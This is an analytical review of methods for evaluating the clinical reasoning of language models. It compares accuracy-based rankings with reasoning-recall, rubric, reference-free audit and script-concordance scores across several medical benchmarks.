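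Too much detail can make a score less meaningful. In the pilot for *ClinConsensus*, long rubrics spread the grading across minor points, while short ones missed important content. The final version uses 30 criteria per case. When physicians answered 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that their answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. Some of the missing points may have been real omissions, but others were probably things that a competent doctor would not bother to write down.

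A project can also get more from its budget by combining a cheap judge's ratings with expert ratings of a random sample. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) analyses this approach. The best sample size depends on how much more the experts cost and how large the judge's errors are compared with the natural variation in the experts' ratings. On MedThink-Bench, expert grading costs about $12 per question at $100 an hour, while the judge costs less than a fifth of a cent. At those prices, a small expert sample is usually the best use of money, but it needs to be larger if the judge proves unreliable on a new model's answers.

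## Does grading the reasoning change the verdict that answers alone would give?

Grading the reasoning can reverse a ranking based on answers alone. On MedThink-Bench, OpenAI's o3 answered more questions correctly than any of the other eleven models, but two open medical models with much lower accuracy scored higher than o3 for reasoning.

| Model | Answer accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Reasoning |
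|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 69.2% (65.2% to 73.2%), the highest | Below the other two |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 49.0% (44.6% to 53.2%) | Among the top three |
| MedGemma-27B | 38.4% (34.2% to 42.6%) | 0.76 from the experts, the highest |

Zhou and colleagues also place DeepSeek-R1 in the top three for reasoning, but write elsewhere that Qwen3-32B beat it. The order below the first two is therefore unclear. o3 led in none of the ten medical domains and trailed the leading model in each by an average of 0.11, possibly in part because it writes out little of its reasoning.

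A hospital that chose by reasoning score would pick MedGemma, which got 62% of the questions wrong but whose rationales contained 76% of the necessary steps, according to the experts. Even if MedGemma covered every step on the questions it got right, those questions would contribute only 0.384 to its average of 0.759. The other 0.375 would have to come from the 61.6% of questions it got wrong, so its rationales for those questions must have contained at least 61% of the steps on average (0.375 / 0.616 = 0.61). As in the pneumonia case, a model can get most of the credit by covering the preliminary steps and still miss the one step that decides between the options.

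Part of the gap may be an artefact of how Zhou and colleagues extracted the final answers. They used pattern-matching rules, so a model that worded its choice unexpectedly would lose accuracy but keep its reasoning score. For a medical model, 38% is low enough that this is worth checking.

Accuracy and reasoning scores were still correlated, at an average of 0.44 when the experts scored the reasoning and 0.46 when the judge did. These averages appear to measure, question by question, whether a model tends to be right where its rationale scores well. If 0.44 held for MedGemma, its reasoning score would average about 0.94 on questions it got right and 0.64 on those it got wrong. Even 0.64 is well above the 0.45 that Med42-70B averaged over all its answers.

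### Did the models remember the questions?

Some of the models' accuracy may reflect contamination, meaning that test questions appeared in their training data. MedGemma and Llama-3.3-70B were less accurate on questions with no sign of contamination, but their reasoning scores did not fall. The other nine models that Zhou and colleagues checked had contamination rates below 8%.

Contamination doesn't explain why MedGemma beat o3 on reasoning but trailed it on accuracy. Seeing the test questions in training would have raised MedGemma's accuracy, so a cleaner test would make the contrast sharper. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B also beat o3 on reasoning and showed no signs of contamination. But Zhou and colleagues could not check o3, because their method requires control over the randomness of a model's output, which o3 doesn't allow. Some of o3's lead in accuracy could therefore come from memorized questions.

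Zhou and colleagues take the steady reasoning scores as evidence that contamination hardly affects this kind of grading. But if a model gets more answers wrong on unfamiliar questions and its reasoning score doesn't change, the score may not reflect whatever caused the extra errors.

### Why the two scores rose together on case reports

The two measures seem to agree much better on MedCaseReasoning, where Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between models' diagnostic accuracy and their reasoning recall. They suggest that recall can serve as a proxy for performance. However, their p-value implies that the correlation is based on only eight models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.94. The true relationship could easily be as weak as the one on MedThink-Bench.

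Wu and colleagues' correlation also compares the average scores of different models, whereas the MedThink-Bench correlation appears to compare questions. A model that knows more medicine will usually have a better average on both measures, even if many of its good rationales end in a wrong answer. Liu and Kolachalama's counts of patient details were similarly linked to accuracy, strongly across models but hardly at all for individual responses.

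The correlation also depends on which models it includes, and it leaves out o3, the model with the sharpest reversal on MedThink-Bench. On MedCaseReasoning, o3 had the highest accuracy, with at least one correct diagnosis in ten attempts for 64.5% of cases. But Wu and colleagues could not score its recall because OpenAI doesn't release its full trace.

Scoring traces from correct attempts when available probably strengthened the link as well. DeepSeek-R1 had such a trace for 48% of cases, compared with 29% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Traces that reach the right diagnosis are likely to include more of the clinicians' reasons, so this rule gives the more accurate model an advantage in recall.

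Even so, some models ranked in a different order on recall than on accuracy. The small medical model m1-7b-23k had higher recall than MedReason-8B (50% against 41%) but lower accuracy (29% against 38%).

A larger reversal appeared on the same benchmark when other researchers included a leading commercial model. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model, MedGuideX-9B, on decision rules from clinical guidelines. It diagnosed 41.4% of the cases correctly, compared with 55.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.0, but its reasoning recall was higher, at 62.8% compared with 50.8%.

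*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports an intermediate correlation of 0.56 between reasoning scores and accuracy across 17 models, which had to request the patient information they wanted. The study scored reasoning with an adapted version of Revised-IDEA, the 10-point scale for doctors' notes, rather than by comparison with a reference rationale. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 8.90 for reasoning, but its 56.4% accuracy was below the median. This study also had to leave out the GPT-5 and Gemini models, which provide only summaries of their reasoning.

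### Right answers with faulty reasons

Correlations are useful for choosing a model, but a doctor who already uses a model has to judge individual answers. That doctor has reason to care how often a correct answer comes with bad reasoning.

In an early study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 with vision 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, so on answers alone the model looked as good as a physician. The physicians then checked its rationales against the journal's official explanations and found flaws in the rationales for 35.5% of its correct answers, or about 60 of 169.

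Most of the flaws were in the model's image descriptions, which were wrong or incomplete in 27.2% of correct answers. The reasoning was flawed in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case the model correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another it chose the right answer but gave no sound reason for ruling out a disorder with similar eye signs.

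The number of flaws found depends on the grader. Jin and colleagues assigned one physician to each of nine specialties. Physicians who answered more of the quizzes correctly tended to find more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Less knowledgeable graders probably miss errors, so the true rate could be higher than 35.5%.

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, studied GPT-4's answers to written exam questions with the options removed. In a sample of 100 rationales, they found false logic in 18% of those for correct answers and 65% of those for wrong ones. Their best prompts gave GPT-4 an accuracy of 78%. If the sample is representative, the chance that an answer is right despite a fault in its logic is

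$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{fault}) = \frac{0.78 \times 0.18}{0.78 \times 0.18 + 0.22 \times 0.65} \approx 0.50$$

The same calculation gives 89% for an answer without such a fault. Reading the rationale was therefore worthwhile, since finding a fault lowered the chance of a correct answer from 78% to 50%. But neither finding a fault nor finding none settled whether the answer was right. If the graders knew which answers were wrong, they may have looked harder for faults in those.

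The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) cites a much worse result from a study of rheumatoid arthritis. A model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly, but about 68% of its traces contained a clinically incorrect step. This figure is hard to compare with the others because the share of faulty traces rises with trace length, even when the individual steps are just as accurate. If 90% of steps are correct, roughly the rate Qiu and colleagues measured, and errors are independent, a three-step trace has a 27% chance of containing an error and an eleven-step trace has a 69% chance.

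### Wrong answers with sound reasons

When a model's reasoning is correct but its answer is marked wrong, the mismatch can reveal a problem with the answer key. In *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs* (Wornow, Lozano and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 decided from medical notes whether patients met the entry criteria for a clinical trial. Two clinicians reviewed 486 of its rationales. They judged 89% of the rationales for correct decisions and 67% of those for wrong decisions to be fully correct.

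Wornow and colleagues suggest that some labels were wrong or that clinicians could reasonably disagree about them. Both are plausible, because the two experts who labelled the patients had a kappa of only 0.54. Defining the criteria more specifically also raised GPT-4's F1 score, averaged over the criteria, from 0.75 to 0.81, so some of its apparent errors probably came from reading a vague criterion differently from the experts.

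The grading method may also explain the 67%. The clinicians checked how accurately each rationale matched the patient's record, so a rationale could match the record, reach the wrong conclusion and still pass. The 67% is a reason to re-examine those labels before counting the decisions against the model, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of the wrong decisions were defensible.

Ajmal M. and colleagues looked for the correct diagnosis in the reasoning traces behind wrong answers. For *CLExEval*, clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, removing more of the important clues each time, and two models answered all 200. GPT-4o-mini got 86 wrong, and the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in its trace in 68.6% of these. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B got 100 wrong, and the correct diagnosis appeared in its trace in 44.0%.

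They interpret this as a failure to commit to a diagnosis the model had already considered. But a program detected the mentions, and a model can mention a diagnosis without arguing for it. GPT-4o-mini tends to list many possible diseases, so the right one may appear even if the model had no good reason to choose it. Graders need to distinguish a diagnosis that the trace supports from one that it merely lists. The judge on MedThink-Bench failed to do this when it credited an idea that Qwen3-32B had rejected.

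Expert grading widened the gap between GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT but did not change which one ranked higher. GPT-4o-mini was right on 57% of the versions and HuatuoGPT on 50%. A panel of two physicians and two senior interns graded their reasoning on a seven-part rubric, and the average scores were 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.70 for HuatuoGPT. The gap was widest for reasoning about alternative diagnoses, where they scored 0.88 and 0.55.

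Some of GPT-4o-mini's advantage may come from good writing. On the versions with the fewest clues, it still scored 0.88 for communication, but it was right only 32.5% of the time. LLM judges did not reliably reject flawed outputs that were fluently written. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four LLM judges 142 outputs that the panel had marked as failures, along with the correct diagnosis for each. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score. All four judges were small models, and none had a physician's list of steps to check against.

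### Testing earlier decisions with an answer key

A benchmark can test part of the diagnostic process without grading rationales. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases that unfold in stages. At each stage, the models had to select every correct option from a list, and medical students marked their choices against a key. The models generally did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where often more than 80% of their answers were not fully correct. Scoring only the final diagnosis would not have revealed this weakness.

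The 80% failure rate overstates the weakness, because an answer failed if it missed a single correct option or included a single wrong one. The average score for the differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points lower than for the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, so some models may do better in normal use.

To reward balanced performance, Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on five types of question as a five-sided shape and used its area as a single score. They argue that this score reveals important differences in reasoning that accuracy hides. Grok 4 scored 0.78 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.64, while plain accuracy for all the models fell between 0.81 and 0.90. But most of the wider spread comes from squaring, because area grows with the square of accuracy. A model with 81% accuracy on every type would score 0.81² = 0.66, and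 one with 90% would score 0.81. The new score also ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does (rank correlation 0.98). The useful information is in the separate results for each type of question.

### Comparing reasons when both answers are right

A grader who knows that an answer is wrong may struggle to judge the reasoning on its merits. To avoid this problem in their physician study, Shen and colleagues sampled 30 cases from MedCaseReasoning in which both MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5.0 had given the correct diagnosis. The models would tie on every case if only answers were graded, so any preference has to come from the rationales.

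Two physicians each compared 20 pairs of responses, with ten cases in common, for a total of 40 comparisons. They saw the responses in random order and didn't know which model had written which. For each pair, they chose the better response on four qualities or marked the two as the same:

| Quality | MedGuideX-9B better | GPT-5.0 better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the evidence in the case | 17 | 3 | 20 |
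| Valid reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Complete reasoning | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clear reasoning | 17 | 16 | 7 |

Shen and colleagues exclude ties from these win rates, which gives MedGuideX-9B 85% for faithfulness to the evidence, but the physicians saw no difference in faithfulness in half of the comparisons. The model's advantage in completeness is much clearer and fits its higher reasoning recall. The 23 to 6 result for validity is probably the most important, because a response can't win on validity just by mentioning more findings.

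Because the comparison was limited to cases that both models solved, its cases are probably easier than average. MedGuideX-9B got 59% of the whole benchmark wrong, and the study doesn't show how well either model reasons when it reaches a wrong answer, which is when a doctor most needs to notice a fault. The selection may also have been imperfect, since one of the two responses on the paper's sample questionnaire page gives a wrong diagnosis and should have been excluded.

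### Which score better predicts performance on new patients?

A hospital choosing between a model with better answers and one with better reasoning needs to know which score better predicts performance on its own patients. There is little direct evidence on this. The closest comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who also tested their models on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Across the nine models for which they report both scores, the two MedCaseReasoning scores predict accuracy on the journal's cases about equally well, with correlations of 0.85 for reasoning recall and 0.84 for accuracy.

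Recall accounts for 72% of the variation in accuracy on the journal's cases and MedCaseReasoning accuracy for 70%, but the two together account for about 89%. Recall may therefore carry some information that accuracy lacks. The calculation is fragile, however, because it rests on only nine models, three of which are retrained versions of others. The journal's cases are also published reports of difficult diseases, so they resemble the benchmark's cases more than those on a typical ward.

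Wu and colleagues' training experiment gives some further support. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasons from case reports, its accuracy on the journal's cases rose from 21% to 31%. But the training examples also included the diagnoses, so the gain could have come from either.

The hospital data from Shen and colleagues represent ordinary patients better than case reports do, but they allow a comparison of only two models. On 1,000 hospital records of patients with one of four acute abdominal diseases, MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5.0 both diagnosed about 85% correctly. On 1,000 emergency visits from ER-Reason, GPT-5.0 was right 33.7% of the time and MedGuideX-9B 28.7%. On case reports, MedGuideX-9B had higher reasoning recall than GPT-5.0 but much lower accuracy. It did not diagnose better than GPT-5.0 on either set of hospital data, though it was about as accurate on abdominal disease.

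A better test would score a few dozen models on both measures and then compare their diagnoses for later patients once the outcomes are known. Researchers could also change one decisive detail in each case and see whether models with sound reasons are more likely to change their answers correctly. That would show whether grading the reasoning helps identify models that are right by luck.

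## Is a model wrong when it departs from the physician's rationale?

Reasoning recall counts every step of the physician's rationale that a model leaves out as a fault. But a rationale can justify an answer without including every good argument for it, and another doctor might get from the same findings to the same answer by a different or shorter route. So a model can lose marks for leaving out a step it didn't need.

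### A short sound argument and a long flawed one

Take an invented case. A 58-year-old man who takes a diuretic for high blood pressure wakes with a hot, swollen joint at the base of his big toe. Fluid from the joint contains urate crystals, and a culture grows no bacteria. The diagnosis is gout, and the physicians' rationale has three steps:

1. Sudden pain and swelling at the base of the big toe are typical of gout.
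2. The diuretic raises the level of uric acid in the blood.
3. Urate crystals in the joint fluid confirm the diagnosis.

Model A's rationale is that the man has gout and not an infected joint, because his joint fluid contains urate crystals and grew no bacteria. Those two findings are enough to decide between the diagnoses, but the model's recall is only 1/3. The point about bacteria gets no credit because the physicians did not include it in their rationale.

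Model B's answer covers all three steps but adds two false claims: that a normal blood uric acid level would have ruled out gout, and that urate crystals rule out infection. Uric acid is often normal during an attack, and a joint can have gout and an infection at once. Model B's recall is still 3/3, although a doctor who believed the second claim could leave a future patient's infected joint untreated.

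Research on medical expertise gives some reason to expect good arguments to be short. According to *Expertise in clinical pathology*, students start with long chains of small steps and skip more of the intermediate ones as they gain experience, until they can link a symptom directly to a diagnosis. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes a related finding, the "intermediate effect", in which students recalled more from a case than experts did. A careful student could therefore get a higher score than a consultant if the score counts steps. However, the second finding concerns recalling a case rather than justifying a diagnosis, and both findings are about people, not language models.

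Sometimes a missing step does reveal a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a patient with adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory illness that can look like Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The clinicians rejected the infection because the rash was salmon-coloured and got worse when the fever spiked. The model m1-7b-23k left out this reasoning and diagnosed the infection. An omission matters if the conclusion depends on the missing step. The model needed to account for the rash before diagnosing spotted fever, whereas the diagnosis of gout doesn't depend on the diuretic.

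### Longer traces and hidden ones

On MedCaseReasoning, models that wrote longer traces had higher recall (correlation 0.79). With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.19 to 0.96, which is too wide to tell whether recall is linked more closely to length or to accuracy.

A model that considers more possibilities will write more, so some of the link with length may reflect thoroughness. But a long trace also has more chances to match the reference. Suppose each diagnosis that a model discusses has a 10% chance of matching a given reference reason. A model that discusses five diagnoses has a 41% chance of covering that reason, and one that discusses twenty has an 88% chance, even if its arguments are no better.

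Because case reports are incomplete, Wu and colleagues did not score precision, so nothing in the score offsets the advantage of writing more.

Checklists for grading medical decisions can have the same weakness. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a blog post by allenlimd, criticises the best-known result from Brodeur and colleagues, in which o1-preview scored 89% on a set of patient-management cases and physicians in an earlier study scored 34%. One question awards 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests. Elsewhere in the study, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The graders still rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark.

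Length can't explain all of the models' success in that study, because a longer list of diagnoses doesn't help a model get the first one right. In the study's emergency experiment, o1 put the correct diagnosis first for 67.1% of patients at triage, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two physicians.

Hidden reasoning traces make comparisons even harder. If a benchmark leaves out models with hidden traces, as Wu and colleagues did with o3, its reasoning table may omit the most accurate model. If it instead grades whatever explanation such a model displays, it compares a short account with another model's full working, so the ranking depends partly on how much text each provider releases.

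It would be fairer to ask every model for a justification of the same maximum length and grade only that. This would remove most of the advantage of length and allow o3 to be included. It would also turn the test into one of explaining an answer because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the reasoning o3 writes on request is not the full reasoning behind its diagnosis.

### Training on the rationales

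Wu and colleagues also used their collection to train three small models. They had each model join the extracted reasons into continuous prose without adding information, then trained it on its own version. This kept a stronger model's knowledge out of the training text.

The paper's abstract reports average relative gains of 41% in recall and 29% in accuracy, but its results table shows gains of 29% in recall and 41% in accuracy over ten attempts. The abstract seems to have swapped the two figures.

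| Model | Recall before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4%, 48.6% | 28.7%, 42.5% |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7%, 52.2% | 38.2%, 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1%, 48.5% | 33.2%, 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no added training | 64.2% | 48.0% |

Llama's accuracy rose by almost 15 percentage points while its recall rose by only 3, with overlapping confidence intervals. The swap matters because a larger gain in recall would suggest that the models had mainly learned to sound like case reports. The trained Llama matched DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with much lower recall, so the same recall score can go with very different accuracy in trained and untrained models. This may be partly because the training texts were brief, while DeepSeek-R1 tends to write at length.

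High recall is harder to interpret once a model has trained on such rationales. An untrained model has to cover the clinicians' reasons mostly from general medical knowledge, but a trained one has also learned that case reports typically name a few alternatives and explain why each was rejected. In the Wilson disease case, the trained Llama wrote "We first considered" and listed rejected diagnoses in the voice of the clinical team.

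Models can also learn bad habits from this style. One training text, about abscesses in the Bartholin's glands, states that imaging ruled out a type of groin cyst but doesn't give the findings. A model could learn to write "ruled out" without giving evidence, and a lenient judge might still give it credit. OpenAI's o4-mini summarised the reasons in both the training and test cases and also judged recall, so the trained models may have benefited from learning its way of dividing up an argument.

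The models probably also learned some medicine. Qwen's accuracy rose from 12.3% to 25.2% on the difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which were not in the training data. Wu and colleagues could have checked whether recall still measured reasoning by testing the trained models on something the training didn't directly teach, such as the factual accuracy of each step or the response to a changed finding. If recall improved but these did not, the models would mostly have learned to resemble the reference.

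### Allowing for other routes

One remedy is to collect several rationales per question, score the model against each and keep the highest score. In the gout case, another physician might write only that the crystals show gout and that the negative culture makes infection unlikely. Model A would score 2/2 against that rationale. Pooling both physicians' steps into one list would not solve the problem, because Model A would cover only two of the four steps.

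Uncommon arguments would still be easy to miss. If one doctor in ten would make a given argument, three independently written rationales have a 27% chance of including it, and ten have a 65% chance. Each extra rationale takes about as much work to write as the original, and adding more would not lower Model B's perfect score.

Jiang and colleagues propose sorting the points in a reference into required, optional and prohibited items, weighted in advance by clinical importance. For the gout case, physicians might require mention of the crystals and the negative culture, make the toe and the diuretic optional, and prohibit the claim that crystals rule out infection. Model A would meet both requirements, while Model B would meet only one and make the prohibited claim.

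This scheme ranks the two models correctly, but it depends on physicians agreeing about which steps are necessary. They can also prohibit only the errors they anticipate, so Model B's false claim about uric acid in the blood would go unpenalized unless someone had foreseen it. Jiang and colleagues present the scheme as a design and have not yet built or validated it.

Scoring precision separately would catch both of Model B's errors. Jiang and colleagues support separate scores by citing ExpertLongBench, a set of long writing tasks from nine fields, including medicine. On average, models covered more than two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but the best model's overall F1 score was 33.4 out of 100. Coverage was only weakly correlated with accuracy.

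| Scoring method | Model A (short and sound) | Model B (long and flawed) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall against the original rationale | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Best recall against two rationales | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| Required steps | 2/2 | 1/2, plus a prohibited claim |
| Precision | 2/2 | 3/5 |

A model could get a precision of 1 by writing only "the fluid contains urate crystals", so a benchmark also needs to report recall. It also needs a way to check whether a step that isn't in the reference is true, such as the search of medical sources that Qiu and colleagues use. Of these remedies, separate scores seem the most useful, because they don't require physicians to predict every good argument or every mistake.

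### Checking a trace without a reference

Another approach is to check, without a reference, whether a model's argument is coherent. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested this on UroReason, a benchmark built from 40 real cases in children's urology. A small Qwen model recommended the next step for each patient and explained why. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of its explanations, and only segments they considered clearly correct counted as trustworthy.

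The automatic check, which Kohli and colleagues call an audit, works as follows:

1. It splits the explanation into segments, with the description of the case as the starting point.
2. A language model labels how small groups of earlier segments relate to each later one. They may prove it, suggest it, contradict it or have no clear bearing on it.
3. A fixed search works backwards from each segment. It accepts the segment if some group supports it and every member of that group can itself be traced back to the case.

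One patient had a mild varicocele (swollen veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urethral opening. The Qwen model recommended reassurance without further imaging. The audit found no complete line of support for this advice. The physician also considered it misdirected and wanted the urine stream assessed and follow-up imaging done.

Kohli and colleagues compared the audit with models that judged each segment directly. Their published rates imply that the physicians trusted 160 segments and found problems in the other 145, which allows a comparison in plain counts:

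| Checker | Trustworthy segments accepted | Problem segments flagged | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best audit, with labels from GPT-OSS-120B | 84 of 160 | 93 of 145 | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, judging directly | 152 of 160 | 30 of 145 | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, judging directly | 131 of 160 | 63 of 145 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly | 144 of 160 | 59 of 145 | 67% |

The direct judges accepted far too many segments. Kohli and colleagues conclude that the audit is more reliable, but this depends on their main measure, balanced F1, which heavily penalises a checker that favours either accepting or rejecting. The best audit scored 0.577 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.560, while a coin toss for each segment would score about 0.50. Claude agreed with the physicians clearly more often than the audit did. The audit caught more of the bad segments, but it also rejected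 almost half of the good ones.

This is difficult partly because medical arguments rely on knowledge that nobody writes down. The audit found no usable support in the text for 38% to 46% of segments, depending on which model supplied the labels. Model A could easily run into this problem, because it never explains why urate crystals indicate gout. The audit also doesn't check facts, and Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that a step can pass if it follows coherently from a false premise. Checking without a reference saves physicians the work of writing rationales, but it can still penalise a short argument for leaving background knowledge unstated.

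### Comparing changes of belief

A script concordance test avoids comparing prose. The model answers only with a number from −2 to +2, so padding can't raise the score, any sound reasoning that leads to the number is acceptable, and it doesn't matter if the model's reasoning trace is hidden. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes the format as a test of data interpretation, which is a crucial part of clinical reasoning but not all of it.

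McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten datasets for a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. They compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the study, gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
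| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Wu and colleagues could not score the reasoning of the model that ranked first. Models built for extended reasoning matched or beat students on several tests but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. Extended reasoning did not reliably help, since o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o. The same was true in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study with four models.

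Models gave too many extreme answers and too few answers of 0, which is the answer for a new finding that changes nothing. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. This pattern could also lower a model's score when its answers are mostly right. Under the usual scoring rule, an answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. A model that answers +2 gets 3/6, or half a mark, although nine of the ten experts chose the same direction.

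A low total can therefore come from misreading the evidence or from choosing ratings that are too strong. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* notes that the five-point scale can mislead expert panels too, and cites a recommendation to use three points instead. Reporting the direction of each answer separately from its strength would help distinguish the two problems. Guessing is less of a concern. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018) simulated random answers in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, and these scored about two standard deviations below the average of real examinees.

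The test still relies on expert opinion. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, describes its scores as agreement with pooled opinion rather than with an external standard. In *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning*, examiners rejected a surprising number of apparently good questions because the panel disagreed, sometimes owing to ambiguous wording.

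In ER-Reason, where findings arrive one at a time, Mehandru and colleagues measured the weighted kappa between models and the physicians' consensus. It was 0.54 for Phi-4 and between 0.65 and 0.69 for the other seven models, which are too close together to rank with much confidence on this score. Extended reasoning again brought no clear benefit, and GPT-5.2 did about as well with its thinking mode as without it.

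Mehandru and colleagues also found that models ranked the correct diagnosis first less often as evidence accumulated. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked it first in 73.7% of cases after one finding and 69.2% after five. The researchers attribute the decline to early errors that carry over into later steps. However, only 78 of the 194 cases have five findings, so the later figure describes a different set of patients. Seven of the eight models also did worse on the final diagnosis when they received all the evidence at once, even though they had no earlier errors to carry over. In that condition they had to answer without explaining themselves, which may have hurt their performance.

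A model's changes of belief can also be consistent without being right. Whenever GPT-5.2 raised or lowered its belief in a diagnosis, it moved that diagnosis up or down its ranking to match, but its final diagnosis was wrong in about 30% of cases.

### What happens when models read the physicians' reasons

GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 70.1% to 88.1% (136 to 171 of 194 cases) when it could read all the one-sentence reasons the physicians had given so far. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models' weakness may lie in how they organise and update their beliefs, not only in what they know.

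The experiment can't establish this, because the reasons and the answer key come from the same annotations. A physician who scored a finding −2 also wrote the sentence explaining that score. One sample reason calls a clot in the lung "the least likely diagnosis", which gives the model part of the ranking it is supposed to work out. Some of the improvement may therefore come only from the graders' verdicts contained in the reasons.

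The detailed results fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 Thinking read only the reason for the current finding, its kappa with the physicians' scores rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Adding the earlier reasons lowered it slightly, as it did for all eight models. If the models had learned from the reasons how to weigh evidence, reading more of them should have improved the next score. The models' rankings did keep improving, but each earlier reason also shows where another diagnosis should rank. The evidence isn't conclusive, since each finding concerns a different diagnosis and a lesson from one may not apply to the next. Mehandru and colleagues note that the reasons may have helped partly by directing attention to the most relevant diagnosis.

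A useful control is to give models bad reasons as well. Lopez, Everett and colleagues did this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The models read either an expert's reasoning or a misleading version that omitted the correct diagnosis, and were told to carry out their own analysis. Expert reasoning made them include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, while misleading reasoning lowered the rate by 5.4 points.

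This pattern could mean that models can mostly tell good reasons from bad ones, or it could come from copying. If a model added the list it was given to its own, an expert's list would supply the correct diagnosis, and a misleading list could still leave the model's own correct diagnosis in place. Lopez and colleagues think the gain reflects both better reasoning and copying, and that the two are hard to separate.

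They also had a clinician argue for a particular diagnosis. When GPT-4o had started with the wrong answer, it accepted the correct argument every time. When it had started with the right answer, it switched to a plausible wrong one 97% of the time. The versions of GPT-5 that used extended reasoning accepted correct arguments in only 26% to 28% of cases and wrong ones in 6% to 7%. A model's improvement after reading a physician's reasons therefore depends partly on how readily it changes its answer when challenged.

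ER-Reason could separate these effects by removing any statement of the verdict from the physicians' reasons and adding misleading reasons of similar length. If a model did better with the edited reasons and no worse with the misleading ones, that would be much better evidence that it could use a physician's argument instead of just following it.

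## Can physicians be the standard when a model may reason better?

A score based on likeness to a reference rationale gives no extra credit for a better argument. If the reference contains a mistake, a model even loses marks for avoiding it. Suppose a share $e$ of the reference steps are wrong. A model that states every correct step and none of the wrong ones has a reasoning recall of

$$R = 1 - e$$

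If 7% of the steps in the physicians' rationales are wrong, a model that gives every correct step and none of the wrong ones scores 0.93, while a model that repeats 95% of all the steps, right or wrong, scores 0.95.

This matters because physicians may not always reason better than models. In several recent studies, physicians rated models' written reasoning above that of other physicians.

### Comparisons of written reasoning

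Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences in which an expert, called the discussant, reasons through a difficult case before colleagues. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built a system called CaBot that writes such a discussion from the case presentation. For this comparison, it ran on OpenAI's o3 and could search a database of 1.6 million abstracts up to 25 times. It also received two published discussions of similar cases and instructions to copy their style.

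Five internal medicine physicians (two attendings and three residents) read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the original discussant. They identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials (26%). For 22 of the pairs, they also rated both texts on overall quality, the justification for each diagnosis, the citations and how engaging the text was for learners, and they rated CaBot higher on all four.

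The physicians mostly took the model, CaBot, for the human expert, whereas guessing would have given the right source about half the time. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians could not distinguish the texts, but this result suggests that they noticed a difference and misread it. One praised CaBot's "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the expert's text. The 62 trials amount to 31 decisions, because naming the source of one text settles the other. Correcting for this widens the 95% confidence interval for correct answers from the reported 17% to 38% to about 14% to 43%, which still excludes guessing.

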